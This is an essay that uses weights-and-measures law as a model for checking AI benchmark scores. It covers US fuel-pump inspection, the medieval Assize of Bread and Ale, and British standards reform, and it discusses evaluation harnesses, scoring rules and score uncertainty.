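# Legal metrology as a model for verifying AI evaluation tools

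## What weights-and-measures law checks, and what an AI test score is

Legal metrology is the laws and official controls that apply to measurements used in trade, safety and public administration. Depending on the country, it may cover grocery scales, fuel pumps, police speed meters and blood-pressure monitors. Metrology itself is the science of measurement and is concerned with accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *Legal Metrology* that accuracy is not enough, because a buyer also needs to know that nobody has tampered with the result. Lawmakers try to provide that assurance through inspections, seals and penalties.

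Companies that build AI models also publish measurements, such as the percentage a model scored on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Customers use these figures to choose between models, and governments use them to judge what a model might do. Officials generally don't seal or stamp the software that produces them. In January 2026, when NIST asked for comments on draft guidance for these tests, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

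### Five gallons from one pump

In the United States, state and local government officials test petrol pumps. NIST trains these officials and publishes the model rules, but does not regulate pumps itself. According to NIST's *How Do You Measure Fuel at the Gas Pump?*, an official typically tests a pump at least once a year by pumping five gallons into a certified vessel called a prover. A US gallon is 231 cubic inches, so five gallons is 1,155 cubic inches. The official reads the level in the prover and compares it with the pump's display.

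The written procedure, NIST's *Retail Motor-Fuel Dispensers Single, Dual, and Multi-Product (Except Blenders)* (2025), begins with a long inspection of the pump's markings, seals, hose and price display. It then gives steps to keep other errors out of the volume comparison. The inspector wets a dry prover before using it, sets it level, and reads the bottom of the curved liquid surface at eye level. After emptying a prover through its base, the inspector lets it drain for another 30 seconds. One test runs at full flow and another at a very low flow, because a meter's accuracy can vary with flow rate. If a result is near the legal limit, the inspector repeats the test.

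No meter is exact, so the law sets a tolerance, the largest error it allows. For test draws of up to ten gallons, NIST's *Handbook 44* (2025) allows ordinary fuel pumps an error of one cubic inch plus one more for every gallon on the display. On a five-gallon test, which is 1,155 cubic inches, the tolerance is six cubic inches (roughly 98 millilitres), or 0.52%. A newly installed pump is allowed half that, three cubic inches. NIST's May 2026 FAQ, *Everything you want to know about Commercial Retail Motor Fuel Dispensers*, gives the same two figures. The limit applies in both directions, so a pump that delivers too much fuel also fails.

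Results must also be consistent when an inspector repeats the same draw at the same speed. The highest and lowest may differ by at most 40% of the tolerance for a pump in service, or 2.4 cubic inches here. A pump that reads five cubic inches over on one draw and five under on the next therefore fails, even though each draw alone would pass.

A pump that passes gets a dated sticker. The consequences of failing depend on local law. Zev Yaroslavsky's *A measure of good news?* (2012), an account of an inspector's rounds, describes the practice in Los Angeles County at the time. The county cited the owner, who had 30 days to repair the pump. If the pump was shorting customers, the county shut it until it was repaired, but the station could keep it running if the error favoured the customer.

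### Calibration, verification and the rest of the vocabulary

The prover is a reference standard, which is an object, instrument or procedure of known value against which people compare other instruments. A state laboratory determined the prover's value by calibrating it. Calibration means comparing an instrument with a reference standard and recording its error and the uncertainty of that error. The laboratory puts the result, the standard it used and the date on a calibration certificate, but does not pass or fail the instrument.

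Verification is the official check that an instrument meets legal requirements, and a mark or stamp normally shows that it took place. Suppose a pump displays five gallons but the prover holds 1,151 cubic inches, four too few. Someone calibrating the pump would only record the four-cubic-inch error and its uncertainty. An inspector verifying it must decide whether it passes, which depends on the legal limit as well as the error. A pump that has been in service for years passes because its limit is six cubic inches, but one installed last week fails because its limit is three.

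People mix up these two operations often enough that the intergovernmental body for the field, the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), put a warning about it in its official glossary, *International vocabulary of terms in legal metrology* (2022). The same note separates calibration from adjustment, which is what a technician does to make the instrument read correctly. (OIML also prefers "maximum permissible error" to "tolerance". American officials say tolerance.)

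Measurement uncertainty is a stated range within which the true value is believed to lie, at a given level of confidence. It describes how much the measurer knows, whereas a tolerance is a limit set by a legislator or regulator. An inspector could not use a prover whose own volume was known only to within six cubic inches to determine whether a pump was six cubic inches out. The prover must therefore be calibrated against a better standard, and that standard against a better one again. Traceability is this unbroken chain of calibrations from the working instrument up to a recognised standard. A single missing calibration breaks the chain, so the inspector confirms before starting that the prover has a valid certificate.

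All this concerns one pump on one day. Two other controls deal with the pump's design and the months between visits. Under type approval, officials or their appointed experts examine a design before anyone may use copies of it in trade. In a laboratory, they can test effects that are hard to test on a forecourt, such as those of temperature or radio interference. Most American states require type approval for fuel pumps. Approval of the design does not guarantee every copy, so an official also verifies each new pump before it goes into service. Pumps in use then undergo periodic inspection, either at set intervals or without notice.

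A seal shows whether anyone has altered an instrument since the last check. It can be a physical tag that a technician must break to reach the adjusting mechanism, or it can be electronic. An electronic event logger in a fuel pump must keep a numbered record of each change, with the setting, the date and time, and the new value. A software change that affects the measurement counts as a sealable event, just as turning the adjusting screw does. According to NIST, an inspector can assume that a type-approved instrument is secure if it matches its certificate, including the software version, its seals are intact, and it shows no physical sign of manipulation. The inspector then only has to test the instrument's accuracy and check that the operator uses it properly. Some station owners have nevertheless altered pumps to pass the test and still cheat customers.

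### What stands behind a score of 72%

Suppose a developer announces that its new model scored 72% on a benchmark of science questions. A program called an evaluation harness gave the model the questions, collected its answers and computed the score.

The harness inserts each question into a prompt template, which may add instructions or a few worked examples. It sends the prompt to a particular version of the model, with particular settings. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of words is, and another controls how long the model reasons before it answers. The model may have tools, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A part of the harness called the scorer marks each answer correct or incorrect. The harness may put the same question to the model several times. At the end, it combines the results for all the questions into a percentage.

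Each of these choices can change the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) reviews them. It is the work of government AI institutes from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Some of the causes it lists are easy to overlook. Different hosting companies can serve nominally the same model with materially different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save memory. Answers vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how a host batches requests. If the developer's safeguards are on, the model may refuse some questions, and in the total score a refusal can look the same as not knowing the answer. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore want evaluators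 to report the identity of whatever they test (name, version and any later fine-tuning) and the conditions it ran under (including tools, settings and limits on computation).

The number of attempts matters more than a newcomer might guess. Imagine a model with a 40% chance of solving each task on each try, every try being independent, and a harness that allows three tries. There are at least three respectable ways to turn the results into a score:

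- Averaging over all tries gives 40%.
- Counting a task as solved if any try succeeds, a rule called pass@3, gives 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.
- Requiring a majority of the three gives 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%.

The model and its answers are the same each time. The Network advises choosing the rule that fits what one wants to measure and publishing which rule was used.

For multiple-choice questions, the scorer can be a few lines of code that compare letters. For essays or open-ended advice, it is often another AI model that follows a marking guide, and this judge also makes errors. Carro and colleagues recommend a judge from a different model family, since models tend to favour their own output. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should check a sample of the judge's verdicts against human ones. In metrology terms, that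 check is a small calibration, with human markers as the reference standard.

A score also has an uncertainty, though headlines seldom report it. A model that answers 144 of 200 benchmark questions correctly scores 72%, with a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is roughly 66% to 78%. This calculation treats the 200 questions as a random sample of all the similar questions somebody might have written. In its statistical report AI 800-3, published in February 2026, NIST distinguishes accuracy across all such questions from accuracy on the fixed benchmark, where the only uncertainty comes from variation in the model's answers between attempts. A reader who sees "72%" usually cannot tell which accuracy the developer meant, and nobody has set a tolerance for the score.

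### The harness, the run and the claim

NIST calls automated benchmark tests "a common measurement instrument". The phrase is useful but imprecise, because an outsider who doubts the 72% could be doubting any of three things.

An AI test score involves an instrument, a measurement and a public claim. The instrument is the harness, together with the benchmark and scorer it uses, and it corresponds to a fuel pump. The model corresponds to the fuel. The benchmark does part of the measuring, so it isn't the counterpart of the prover used to check a pump. A prover for harnesses would be something whose correct score people already knew. The measurement is one run of the harness on one model on one day, which corresponds to a sale. The public claim is the announced score, which corresponds to the weight or volume on a package label. Weights-and-measures officials already treat labels as a separate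 matter. In OIML's vocabulary, official supervision includes checking that a package contains the quantity declared on it.

The instrument, the run and the published claim can each be wrong while the other two are sound. A scorer that rejects "(C)" because it expects "C" is a faulty instrument, and it will spoil every run until somebody fixes it. Such faults are one reason two harnesses can score the same model differently. If a sound harness tests a badly hosted copy of the model, the fault is in the run. Or the harness and every run may be sound, but the developer publishes the best of ten runs without mentioning the other nine. Testing the harness would not reveal that omission, just as testing a packer's scale would not reveal a false label.

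An AI test can leave better evidence than a petrol sale. The sale leaves a receipt, and the fuel is soon burnt, but a test run can leave a complete record of every prompt, answer and verdict, so that an outsider could mark the answers again months later. The Network asks evaluators to keep such logs, with the model version, the host, all the settings and the exact version of the code. But American rules require a petrol pump to have a totaliser, a running count of all the fuel it has ever metered, which nobody can reset. The closest equivalent in AI testing is the Network's advice to record the settings that evaluators tried and discarded. That advice is not binding, so a developer who made forty runs can publish only one.

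Legal control over a trade instrument covers every step from the sensor to the first final display or printed receipt, and ends there. The parties to a dispute can rely on the figure displayed or printed at that point. For an AI test, the natural equivalent would be the score the harness writes out when a run finishes, before anybody rounds it or puts it in a chart. Someone would still have to compare that score with the announced one.

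The parts of the two systems correspond fairly well on paper, but the approach may still not work for AI evaluations, and the most obvious reason for doubt is the unit. A pump inspector can take it as given that a gallon is 231 cubic inches, but a benchmark's users have to ask whether its questions measure, for example, scientific reasoning or only recall of textbooks. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, can also inflate a score even when the harness works perfectly. Certifying the harness would resolve neither problem. The open questions are which of the checks on pumps, sales and labels carry over to AI evaluations, and how much a buyer or a regulator could safely conclude from a score that had passed them.

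## Bread, ale and sealed measures in medieval England

Most families in medieval English towns and villages bought much of their bread and ale, because making either took expensive equipment and a lot of labour (Bennett, *The Village Ale-Wife*, 1986). Sellers could cheat them by charging too much, baking small loaves or pouring ale into small cups. Kings and town governments made rules against all three.

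The best-known rules are in the Assize of Bread and Ale ("assize" here means a regulation). Historians usually date it to 1266–67, but the text has no date and scribes copied it loosely. Fennell, in *A fifteenth century baker's price-list*, dates the bread rules to around 1256 and has yet to find two copies with the same wording.

The assize controlled what sellers could charge, while other rules controlled the cups, bushels and weights they used. Nobody sets an official price for a benchmark score, so the rules on measures are the closer precedent for checking an evaluation harness. The bread rules are still worth studying because officials enforced a published formula, and the published version contained mistakes that lasted almost three hundred years.

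### How the weight of a loaf followed the price of wheat

Bakers sold loaves for a farthing (a quarter of a penny), a halfpenny or a penny. Those prices stayed the same from year to year, so the loaf became smaller when wheat became more expensive.

The scale gives both prices and weights in money. Twelve pence (12d) made a shilling (1s), and twenty shillings made a pound. A silver penny was also a unit of weight, so a loaf's weight could be given in shillings. The reference loaf was the farthing wastel, made of fine white flour. When a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) sold for 12d, this loaf had to weigh £6 16s, or about two and a half kilograms.

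Ross (1956), in *The Assize of Bread*, worked out the rule behind the figures. The loaf's weight times the price of wheat, both in shillings, equals 136. If wheat costs 18d, or 1.5 shillings, the loaf should weigh 136 ÷ 1.5 = 90.67 shillings, which is £4 10s 8d. Fordham's text of the statute, in *The Assizes of Bread, Beer, & Lucrum Pistoris*, has the same figure. The rule also matches the statute at 2s, but not at 3s.

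| Price of a quarter of wheat | Weight of the loaf by the rule | Weight in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| 1s | 136s | 136s |
| 1s 6d | 90s 8d | 90s 8d |
| 2s | 68s | 68s |
| 3s | 45s 4d | 48s |
| 3s 6d | 38s 10¼d | 42s |
| 4s | 34s | 36s |
| 6s | 22s 8d | 22s 8d |

Ross traced the three wrong entries to an older scale, apparently from the reign of Henry II (1154–89). On that scale, the loaf lost a shilling of weight for every penny that wheat went up, at least while wheat was fairly cheap. The loaf weighed 48s when wheat was at 3s, 42s at 3s 6d, and 36s at 4s. Whoever compiled the new scale seems to have kept those three entries from the old one. Among the versions Ross compared, a printed edition of 1556 was the first to correct them.

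The mistakes could in principle have put a careful baker in the pillory. Courts fined a baker whose farthing loaf was up to 2s underweight and sent him to the pillory if it was lighter than that. A baker who correctly calculated the weight when wheat cost 3s would have made a loaf 2s 8d below the official figure. Bakers presumably followed the table instead, so this may never have happened. The 2s limit was also the same for every size of loaf, so it was 1.5% of the largest loaf on the scale but almost 18% of the 11s 4d loaf that bakers sold when wheat cost 12s.

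Copying made the problem worse. The statute set the weights of the other breads relative to the wastel. A simnel, for example, weighed 2s less, and the coarse "treet" loaf weighed twice as much. A fourteenth-century Southampton clerk who tried to work out all these weights made many errors. Fennell describes a baker's chart from the mid-fifteenth century. It lists the cheapest loaf, the "horse loaf", at 8 pounds 12s instead of 27 pounds 12s when wheat is at 1s. Wheat was seldom that cheap, so the error perhaps harmed few customers.

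The scale was meant to leave the baker a fair living. For each quarter of wheat the statute allowed him 4d profit, the bran and two loaves, plus small sums for servants, salt, yeast, candles, wood and a cloth for sifting flour. In the version that Ross translates, the money comes to 10¾d. The king's bakers were said to have established these costs by trial.

In practice the scale could not give a baker a steady 10¾d. According to Ross, a baker was expected to sell 418 pounds of bread from each quarter. If those are the same pounds as in the scale, his takings were always about 1.28 times the price of the wheat. With wheat at 12d, he took about 15d and had 3d left over. With wheat at 6s, he took about 92d and had 20d left over, though his candles and salt need not have cost any more. The correct formula would have given him roughly the statutory 10¾d only when wheat was near 3s.

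Historians long regarded the bread laws as badly thought out, partly because they did not provide this stable allowance. In *Baking for the common good*, Davis (2004) argues that the legislators' reasoning best fitted the circumstances and retail practices of the time, but finds one fundamental flaw in the scale's construction that affected its enforcement.

Local magistrates also determined the price of wheat after Michaelmas, at the end of September, and proclaimed it. They could change it during the year, and magistrates in Southampton did so six times in less than twelve months in 1482–83. The price could be 12d in a good year, but it reached 28s 6d in 1315, far above the original scale's maximum of 12s.

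### Ale, and the cup it came in

For ale, the quantity stayed the same and the price changed. When wheat cost about 3s a quarter, barley about 20d to 2s and oats 16d, brewers were to sell two gallons for a penny in cities and three or four gallons for a penny elsewhere. An early Tudor digest of the statutes, *The assize of bread and ale*, adds that a brewer could raise or lower the price by a farthing a gallon only when the price of a quarter of malt had risen or fallen by 12d.

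A fixed price per gallon does little to protect buyers if the measure is too small. In November 1373 London's mayor therefore regulated both price and measure in a single order, which Thomas (1929) summarises in *Roll A 19*. Brewers were to charge 2d a gallon for better ale and 1d for the inferior sort, and to sell it "by the Alderman's sealed measure".

The seal linked the cup to a chain of standards. In the Tudor digest, that chain starts with wheat. A penny had to weigh as much as 32 dry grains from the middle of the ear, twenty pennies made an ounce, twelve ounces a pound, and eight pounds a gallon of wine. Towns kept standard bushels, gallons and yards under the king's iron seal, and losing or neglecting them could cost £100. A seller's measure had to match the king's standard and carry the town's own seal. Today this would be called traceability, although nobody recorded the error or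 uncertainty at each step.

A statute of 1495 tightened the routine by requiring mayors and bailiffs to examine all weights and measures twice a year. They could mark a good one with a crowned H, charging 1d for a bushel measure, and had to burn a bad one at once. The owner paid 6s 8d for a first offence, 13s 4d for a second and 20s for a third, and could then expect the pillory as well. Bristol had a similar custom, according to Bristol Museums. The city checked all measures against its official ones at least twice a year and fined anyone who used an unchecked one, even if it was accurate.

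In London in November 1364, Alice de Caustone admitted selling ale in an unsealed "quart" with an inch and a half of pitch in the bottom and rosemary laid on top to hide it. Officials tested the measure against the city's standard and found that six of these quarts would not fill a gallon. Four should have been enough, so her customers were getting less than two-thirds of the ale they paid for. As Riley records in *Memorials*, the mayor and aldermen sent her to the women's pillory. They had the measure cut in two, tied one half to the pillory and kept the other at the Guildhall.

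Sellers could alter a measure after an official had sealed it. Williams's *Sessions of the Clerk of the Market of the Household in Middlesex* mentions alehouse keepers who reshaped their pewter tankards with a hot iron after an official had stamped them. The inspection and stamp were genuine, but drinkers had neither a seal that would break when someone altered the tankard nor an inspector who came back without warning.

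### Ale-tasters, bailiffs and the clerk of the market

The village inspector was usually a neighbour, called an ale-taster, whom the villagers elected and the local lord's manorial court confirmed. A brewer put out a pole or a branch to show that a batch was ready. The ale-taster was supposed to taste the ale before anyone bought it and report offenders at the next court. Epsom & Ewell History Explorer's *Aletaster of Ewell* gives a later oath in which the ale-taster swears to check that the ale is wholesome, see that it sells at the official price and report "all faults".

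Towns had their bailiffs or specially appointed officers check the bread. According to Ross, they generally did this about once a month, and at least four times a year. Each baker also had to put his own mark on his loaves, so that an official who found an underweight loaf knew whom to summon.

The ORB's *Custumal* describes an unusual extra check in Norwich. Each year the city elected four honest men, two of them bakers, who swore an oath before the community. Twice a year they bought corn with money from the bailiffs, had it ground and sifted, baked bread and sold it. No other baker could sell bread until theirs had gone. The custumal, the city's collection of customs, describes this as a test of the processes. It would have tested the assumptions behind the bread scale by showing how much a quarter of wheat actually yielded and what it cost to bake. Inspectors could not test those assumptions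 by weighing loaves, which shows only whether bakers are following the scale.

Norwich was just as careful with its stamp, evidently to guard against misuse by its own staff. No one could mark a measure unless one of the city's four principal bailiffs was watching, and a junior officer could receive the stamp only in front of his superiors.

The clerk of the market, a member of the royal household, ranked above the local officers. He travelled with the king and had authority within twelve miles of wherever the king was staying. Williams lists what a fourteenth-century clerk took with him: a standard bushel, a gallon, a quart and smaller measures, an ell for cloth, two sets of balances and weights, and three iron seals. He carried them in leather bags and on special saddles, and his party had five servants and no more than six horses.

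When the clerk reached a town, he had the bailiffs summon six townsmen. The six collected every weight and measure in use and a sample loaf from each baker. The clerk compared the measures with his own and destroyed the faulty ones. A jury then answered his questions about the price of corn, false measures and bad meat or wine, and he fined the people it found guilty. Most of this procedure resembles a modern inspection, except for the jury and the destruction of faulty measures.

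The clerk's authority had large gaps. Royal charters kept him out of the City of London, and the Duchy of Lancaster had its own clerk. Elsewhere he came only when the court was nearby. He visited Uxbridge, Staines and Brentford, on the main roads out of London, far more often than other places in Middlesex.

### When a fine was really a fee

In 1408 the ale-taster of Ewell, John Herner, reported five brewers, including himself, for breaking the assize. The court fined them 2d for each brew, 16d in all, and recorded that Herner had done his job well. The fines are hard to read as punishment for cheating.

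Judith Bennett's *Ale, Beer and Brewsters in England*, a history of women's work in brewing between 1300 and 1600, draws on the surviving records of such fines. *Over a barrel*, Chris Humphrey's 1998 review of the book in Times Higher Education, summarises her finding that courts fined most brewers whether or not they had broken the assize, so the fines amounted to a licensing system.

The same names and sums recur in the *Earls Colne Manor Court Rolls*, from a village in Essex. In January 1451 the court fined William Bawme 3d, and John Tredgold and William Scotte 2d each, for breaking the assize as brewers. In June 1454 William Boome, probably the same man, owed 3d again, and the wives of Tredgold and Scotte owed 2d each. Under the statute, a brewer who kept offending was supposed to face public humiliation on a cucking stool or something similar, so these steady fines make more sense as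 a fee for permission to brew.

This weakened enforcement. Customers could not learn from the court which brewers gave short measure, because the honest ones were on the list too. And a brewer who expected to pay 2d in any case saved nothing by being honest. The arrangement did give officials an up-to-date list of everyone who sold ale, and a reason to keep visiting. Courts could still punish serious fraud separately, as London did with Alice de Caustone. Historians can't use the number of fines to estimate how much cheating went on.

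The Crown also had a financial interest. Williams concludes that income from fines was the main reason the clerk's sessions continued into the eighteenth century. In 1327 the clerk sometimes fined groups rather than individual offenders. He charged the bakers and brewers of Acton a lump sum of 10s for breaches of the assize, false bushels and the town's failure to have a pillory and stocks. A statute of 1389–90 forbade the clerk to fine whole towns in this way.

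### Local bushels and interested inspectors

Magna Carta promised a single measure of corn for the whole kingdom in 1215, but measures continued to vary. A statute of Richard II required one weight and one measure throughout England, but exempted Lancashire because people there had always used a larger measure. The 1495 statute exempted Cornwall and Devon. Buyers on board ship could use a "water measure" of five pecks, although an ordinary bushel holds four. A bushel that was legal in one place could therefore be false in another. In the seventeenth century, one critic of the clerk complained that the bushels and pecks in the local market still differed after all the time and expense of the clerk's sessions.

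Parliament was also concerned about who did the checking. In 1318 it banned town officers who supervised the assize of wine and food from trading in either while in office. In 1512 it lifted the ban, but required any town that chose a food or wine seller for such a post to elect two honest men from outside the trade to set prices with him. Norwich's four testers, half of them bakers, were a similar compromise. The people who know most about a trade usually earn their living from it, a problem that also affects AI auditors.

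Tradesmen disliked the clerk of the market, mainly for charging to seal their measures. By 1639 the complaints were so loud that Charles I forbade him to take these fees. During the Civil War the clerk followed the king to Oxford, leaving the tradesmen of Middlesex free of him. Some of his fiercest critics came to regret it. In 1655 and 1656 Oliver Cromwell tried to revive the office because, in Williams's account, weights and measures had got badly out of hand without regular inspections. This evidence comes from complaints rather than a count of false measures, but it suggests that the clerk's visits had done some good despite the fees.

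### Oxford, where the bakers obeyed

The fullest records of the bread assize come from much later. The University controlled the assize in Oxford, and its officials' good records survive for 1692–1700 and 1733–1836. Thwaites, in *The Assize of Bread in 18th-Century Oxford*, used them to find out whether the old law still worked. Officials set the assize throughout the century, checked loaves and punished bakers who sold underweight ones, and most bakers obeyed. Thwaites warns that other towns may have been different. Elsewhere in Oxfordshire, officials probably did not enforce the assize regularly.

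Yet bread in Oxford was probably too expensive. For most of the century officials based the scale on the second-highest price of wheat in the market, so most bakers had paid less. They then added an allowance for the baker's costs, and this allowance rose from 9d a bushel in 1733 to 1s 9d in 1805. Parliament's new table of 1758 also assumed that a baker would get 365 pounds of bread from a quarter of wheat, down from 417. Oxford did not start using this table until 1769. The change cut the penny household loaf from 18 ounces 9 drams to 16 ounces 6 drams when the assize stood at 5s, though bakers could get more bread from their wheat than the table assumed. One Oxford baker recalled in 1867 that bakers could have sold below the official price and still made a profit, but that most kept to it.

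The weighing in Oxford may have been accurate, but the assumptions behind the table were wrong. Regular trial bakings like Norwich's could have exposed the errors.

In years of shortage the scale could hurt bakers instead. In September 1800 a crowd pressed local farmers to lower their prices, and on the 20th the farmers all offered wheat in Oxford market at £20 a load, when the going rate was about £35. Officials set the assize on the cheap wheat. At least nine bakers bought some, but the rest had to sell bread at a loss, and the city and the University together paid the bakers about £237 in compensation. An older article that jefftk quotes in *English Bread Regulations* reports that critics of the University claimed it had put the average price of a bushel in November 1801 at 7s 9d instead of the true 8s 4¾d. They said this made bakers lose 3s 4d on every sack of flour.

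Thwaites's conclusion about the assize is fairly favourable. The University, the bakers and the poor all seem to have valued it, and the sense of security it gave them may have mattered more than a penny off the price of a loaf. In 1800 one Oxford rioter was angry specifically with the people who set the assize, because he reckoned that bread should have become cheaper given the price of corn. He evidently accepted the rule and thought that officials were misapplying it. But this trust is weak evidence that the rule was good, since people in Oxford went on trusting it while it probably kept their bread expensive.

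Parliament abolished the assize of bread for London in 1822 and for the rest of the country in 1836. The control of weights and measures continued, and passed to salaried inspectors during the nineteenth century.

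## From the Imperial gallon to the calibration certificate, 1824 to today

In 1820 England had more than one gallon. The ale gallon held 282 cubic inches and the wine gallon 231, so a pint, which is an eighth of a gallon, was 22% bigger for ale than for wine. The Weights and Measures Act of 1824 replaced them with a single Imperial gallon. This was the volume of ten pounds of distilled water, weighed in air at 62 degrees Fahrenheit with the barometer at 30 inches (Metric Views, *Was the 1824 Weights and Measures Act a help or a hindrance*, 2024). It came to about 277 cubic inches, close to the old ale gallon. The United States kept the wine gallon, and its petrol pumps still use it.

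Parliament also wanted a way to rebuild the yard and the pound if anyone lost or damaged the originals. Whiteley gives both methods in *The Law Relating to Weights, Measures, and Weighing Machines*, a barrister's handbook of 1879. A pendulum that beat seconds in London, in a vacuum at sea level, was 39.1393 inches long, and a yard was 36 of those inches. A cubic inch of distilled water weighed 252.458 grains, and a pound was 7,000 grains.

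The fire that burned down the Houses of Parliament in October 1834 destroyed the standard yard and pound. By then scientists no longer trusted the legal methods for recreating them, because the length of a seconds pendulum depends on local gravity and they doubted how accurately anyone could measure the density of water. The restorers instead worked from careful copies of the lost standards, and in 1855 Parliament removed the old methods from the law. The gallon did not have to be restored separately, since anyone with an accurate pound weight and distilled water could recreate it.

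### The stamp on the pint pot

Under the 1824 Act, people could keep using a local measure if its ratio to the Imperial standard was common knowledge. Parliament ended this in August 1834 with *An Act to amend and render more effectual Two Acts*, which also created the inspectors.

Magistrates in each county had to decide how many copies of the standards they needed, buy copies that the Exchequer had checked and stamped, and appoint inspectors to look after them. By March 1836 every county had to report to the Home Secretary whether it had bought the copies. An inspector gave a £100 bond for good conduct, recorded every comparison in a book and issued a certificate to anyone who asked.

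From January 1835, publicans in Great Britain had to have an inspector check each metal pint pot against the county's copy of the standard and stamp it, for a fixed fee. Using an unstamped pot was an offence even if it held exactly a pint, and any sale made with one was void. Forging a stamp carried a fine of £10 to £50, and an informer could collect half of a fine. Two or more magistrates could enter any shop or warehouse, test the measures there and hold suspect ones for the inspector, but inspectors could not yet enter a pub on their own authority.

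In 1835 Parliament replaced this Act with a similar one, which remained the main law until 1878. The Act of 1878 mostly consolidated the existing rules, but it closed several gaps. Wooden and earthenware measures lost their exemption from checking. A court could now presume that a trader who possessed a false measure used it for trade, unless the trader proved otherwise. The fine was up to £5, or £10 for a second offence within five years. A measure also counted as false if its error harmed the seller, which mattered for scrap dealers and others who bought goods by weight. Using an accurate scale dishonestly was a separate offence.

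At the time, the accused could not give evidence, so Whiteley advised that the only way to dispute an inspector's reading was to call in an independent witness while the inspector was still testing.

An Act of 1889 extended compulsory stamping to weighing machines. By then the whole system was in place, and the Board of Trade's *Weights and Measures Regulations, 1907* describe how it worked. Inspectors visited every trader at least once a year, with surprise visits in between. They cancelled the stamp on faulty equipment by punching a six-pointed star over it, but if the fault was less serious, they could give the trader up to 28 days to correct it.

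The limits for a measure in use favoured the customer. The measure could be too big by the full amount allowed at its first stamping, but too small by only half that amount. When re-verifying a glass or earthenware measure, an inspector could skip the test if the stamp was intact, presumably because alehouse keepers could not reshape a glass as they had reshaped their pewter tankards.

### Why uniformity took so long

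Lord Carysfort's parliamentary committees proposed a uniform system in 1758 and 1759, but Parliament did not act for decades. Velkar (2008), in *Markets, Standards and Transactions*, a study of measurement in nineteenth-century British trade, describes how reformers repeatedly backed away from full uniformity. Carysfort's first report proposed replacing all local units, but the second accepted that some customs should stay. In 1819 another committee warned of the "great difficulty of effecting any radical changes". Even after it was banned, the old Winchester bushel survived in some market towns for most of the nineteenth century.

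Velkar draws on a 1993 article about the reforms by the historian Julian Hoppit, who held that the variety of local measures complicated trade within Britain but recognised that it could also be useful. Larger land measures in poor districts, for example, could work as a handicap system that let farmers on bad soil trade on equal terms with farmers on good soil.

Some local measures also carried information that a plain bushel did not. Around 1830, Sheffield merchants bought wheat from Lynn by a bushel weighing 63 pounds, and wheat from Hull by a bushel weighing 60. Denser grain made better bread, so the weight indicated quality as well as quantity. Coal merchants built a discount of about 5% into their measure by giving 21 units for the price of 20. Other customs mainly helped whoever could buy by a large measure and sell by a small one.

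Whitman's *Toward an economic theory of customary measurement* argues that units which look arbitrary often saved people trouble. A pint, for instance, is a gallon halved three times, and halving is easy to check because anyone can pour a liquid into two identical vessels and compare the levels.

These explanations are plausible, but Velkar's most useful point is that a uniform unit does not guarantee a reliable measurement. Much depends on how people use it. In 1877–78 the Board of Trade tested ways of levelling the corn in a bushel measure, and Whiteley reports the results:

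| How the measurer levelled the corn | Weight of corn in the bushel |
|---|---|
| True contents | 57 lb 2 oz |
| Flat strike | 57 lb 3 oz |
| Round stick | 57 lb 9 oz |
| Round stick, then shaking the measure | 62 lb 15 oz |

The last figure is 10% above the first, although both come from the same legal bushel. The 1878 Act nevertheless prescribed the round stick, the less accurate of the two tools. Two laboratories that run the same AI benchmark with different prompts and settings are much like two corn dealers who use different sticks.

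A reform could also leave the meaning of a unit unclear. A sack of coke was legally three heaped bushels. When Parliament abolished heaping, it did not redefine the sack, so the large London gas companies went on supplying about 8,446 cubic inches a sack while retail dealers generally supplied about 6,655. The 1878 Act dealt with this by no longer recognising the sack.

### From the county's copy to the speed of light

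A county's standard measure was itself a copy that would wear over time, so the 1878 Act set a timetable for checking each level of the chain against a better one.

| Standard | What officials compared it with | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary copies of the yard and pound | Each other | Every 10 years |
| Parliamentary copies of the yard and pound | The imperial standards | Every 20 years |
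| Board of Trade standards | Parliamentary copies | At least every 5 years |
| Local standard weights | Board of Trade standards, or a recently checked local standard | Every 5 years |
| Local standard measures, such as a gallon | Board of Trade standards, or a recently checked local standard | Every 10 years |

A local standard that wasn't checked on schedule was no longer legal, however accurate it was. The Board of Trade used one parliamentary copy for routine comparisons, to save wear on the original. Another copy was walled up in the Palace of Westminster and exempt from the scheduled checks. In December 1907, The London Gazette (1907) printed a table that allowed a local standard yard to be up to a hundredth of an inch too long or too short.

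This chain stopped at the national border. In 1875 seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention in Paris. The treaty gave them a common basis for agreeing on units and founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French initials). More than 100 countries now take part in the bureau's work, according to BIPM and OIML's *National Metrology Systems*.

British units are now defined in terms of metric ones. The gallon has been exactly 4.54609 litres since 1985, according to ProofWiki's *Definition:Gallon (Imperial)/Historical Note*, so a pint is about 568.3 millilitres. A litre is a thousandth of a cubic metre, and a metre is the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. The reformers of 1824 had also hoped to base their units on a natural standard, but the pendulum was a poor choice.

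Most countries that do serious measurement work have a national metrology institute, such as the National Physical Laboratory in Britain or NIST in the United States. The institute maintains the country's best standards and calibrates other laboratories' standards. Those laboratories then calibrate the flasks, weights and thermometers that inspectors and factories use.

Customers can't easily judge a laboratory's quality, so an accreditation body does it. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authoritative body that a laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. Assessors judge calibration laboratories against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, which covers matters such as staff, equipment, methods, records and independence from commercial pressure. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) helps countries accept the work of each other's accredited laboratories.

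Under the CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement of 1999, national institutes accept each other's standards and certificates. The arrangement relies on comparisons, in which several institutes typically measure the same travelling object in turn and an organiser compares their results.

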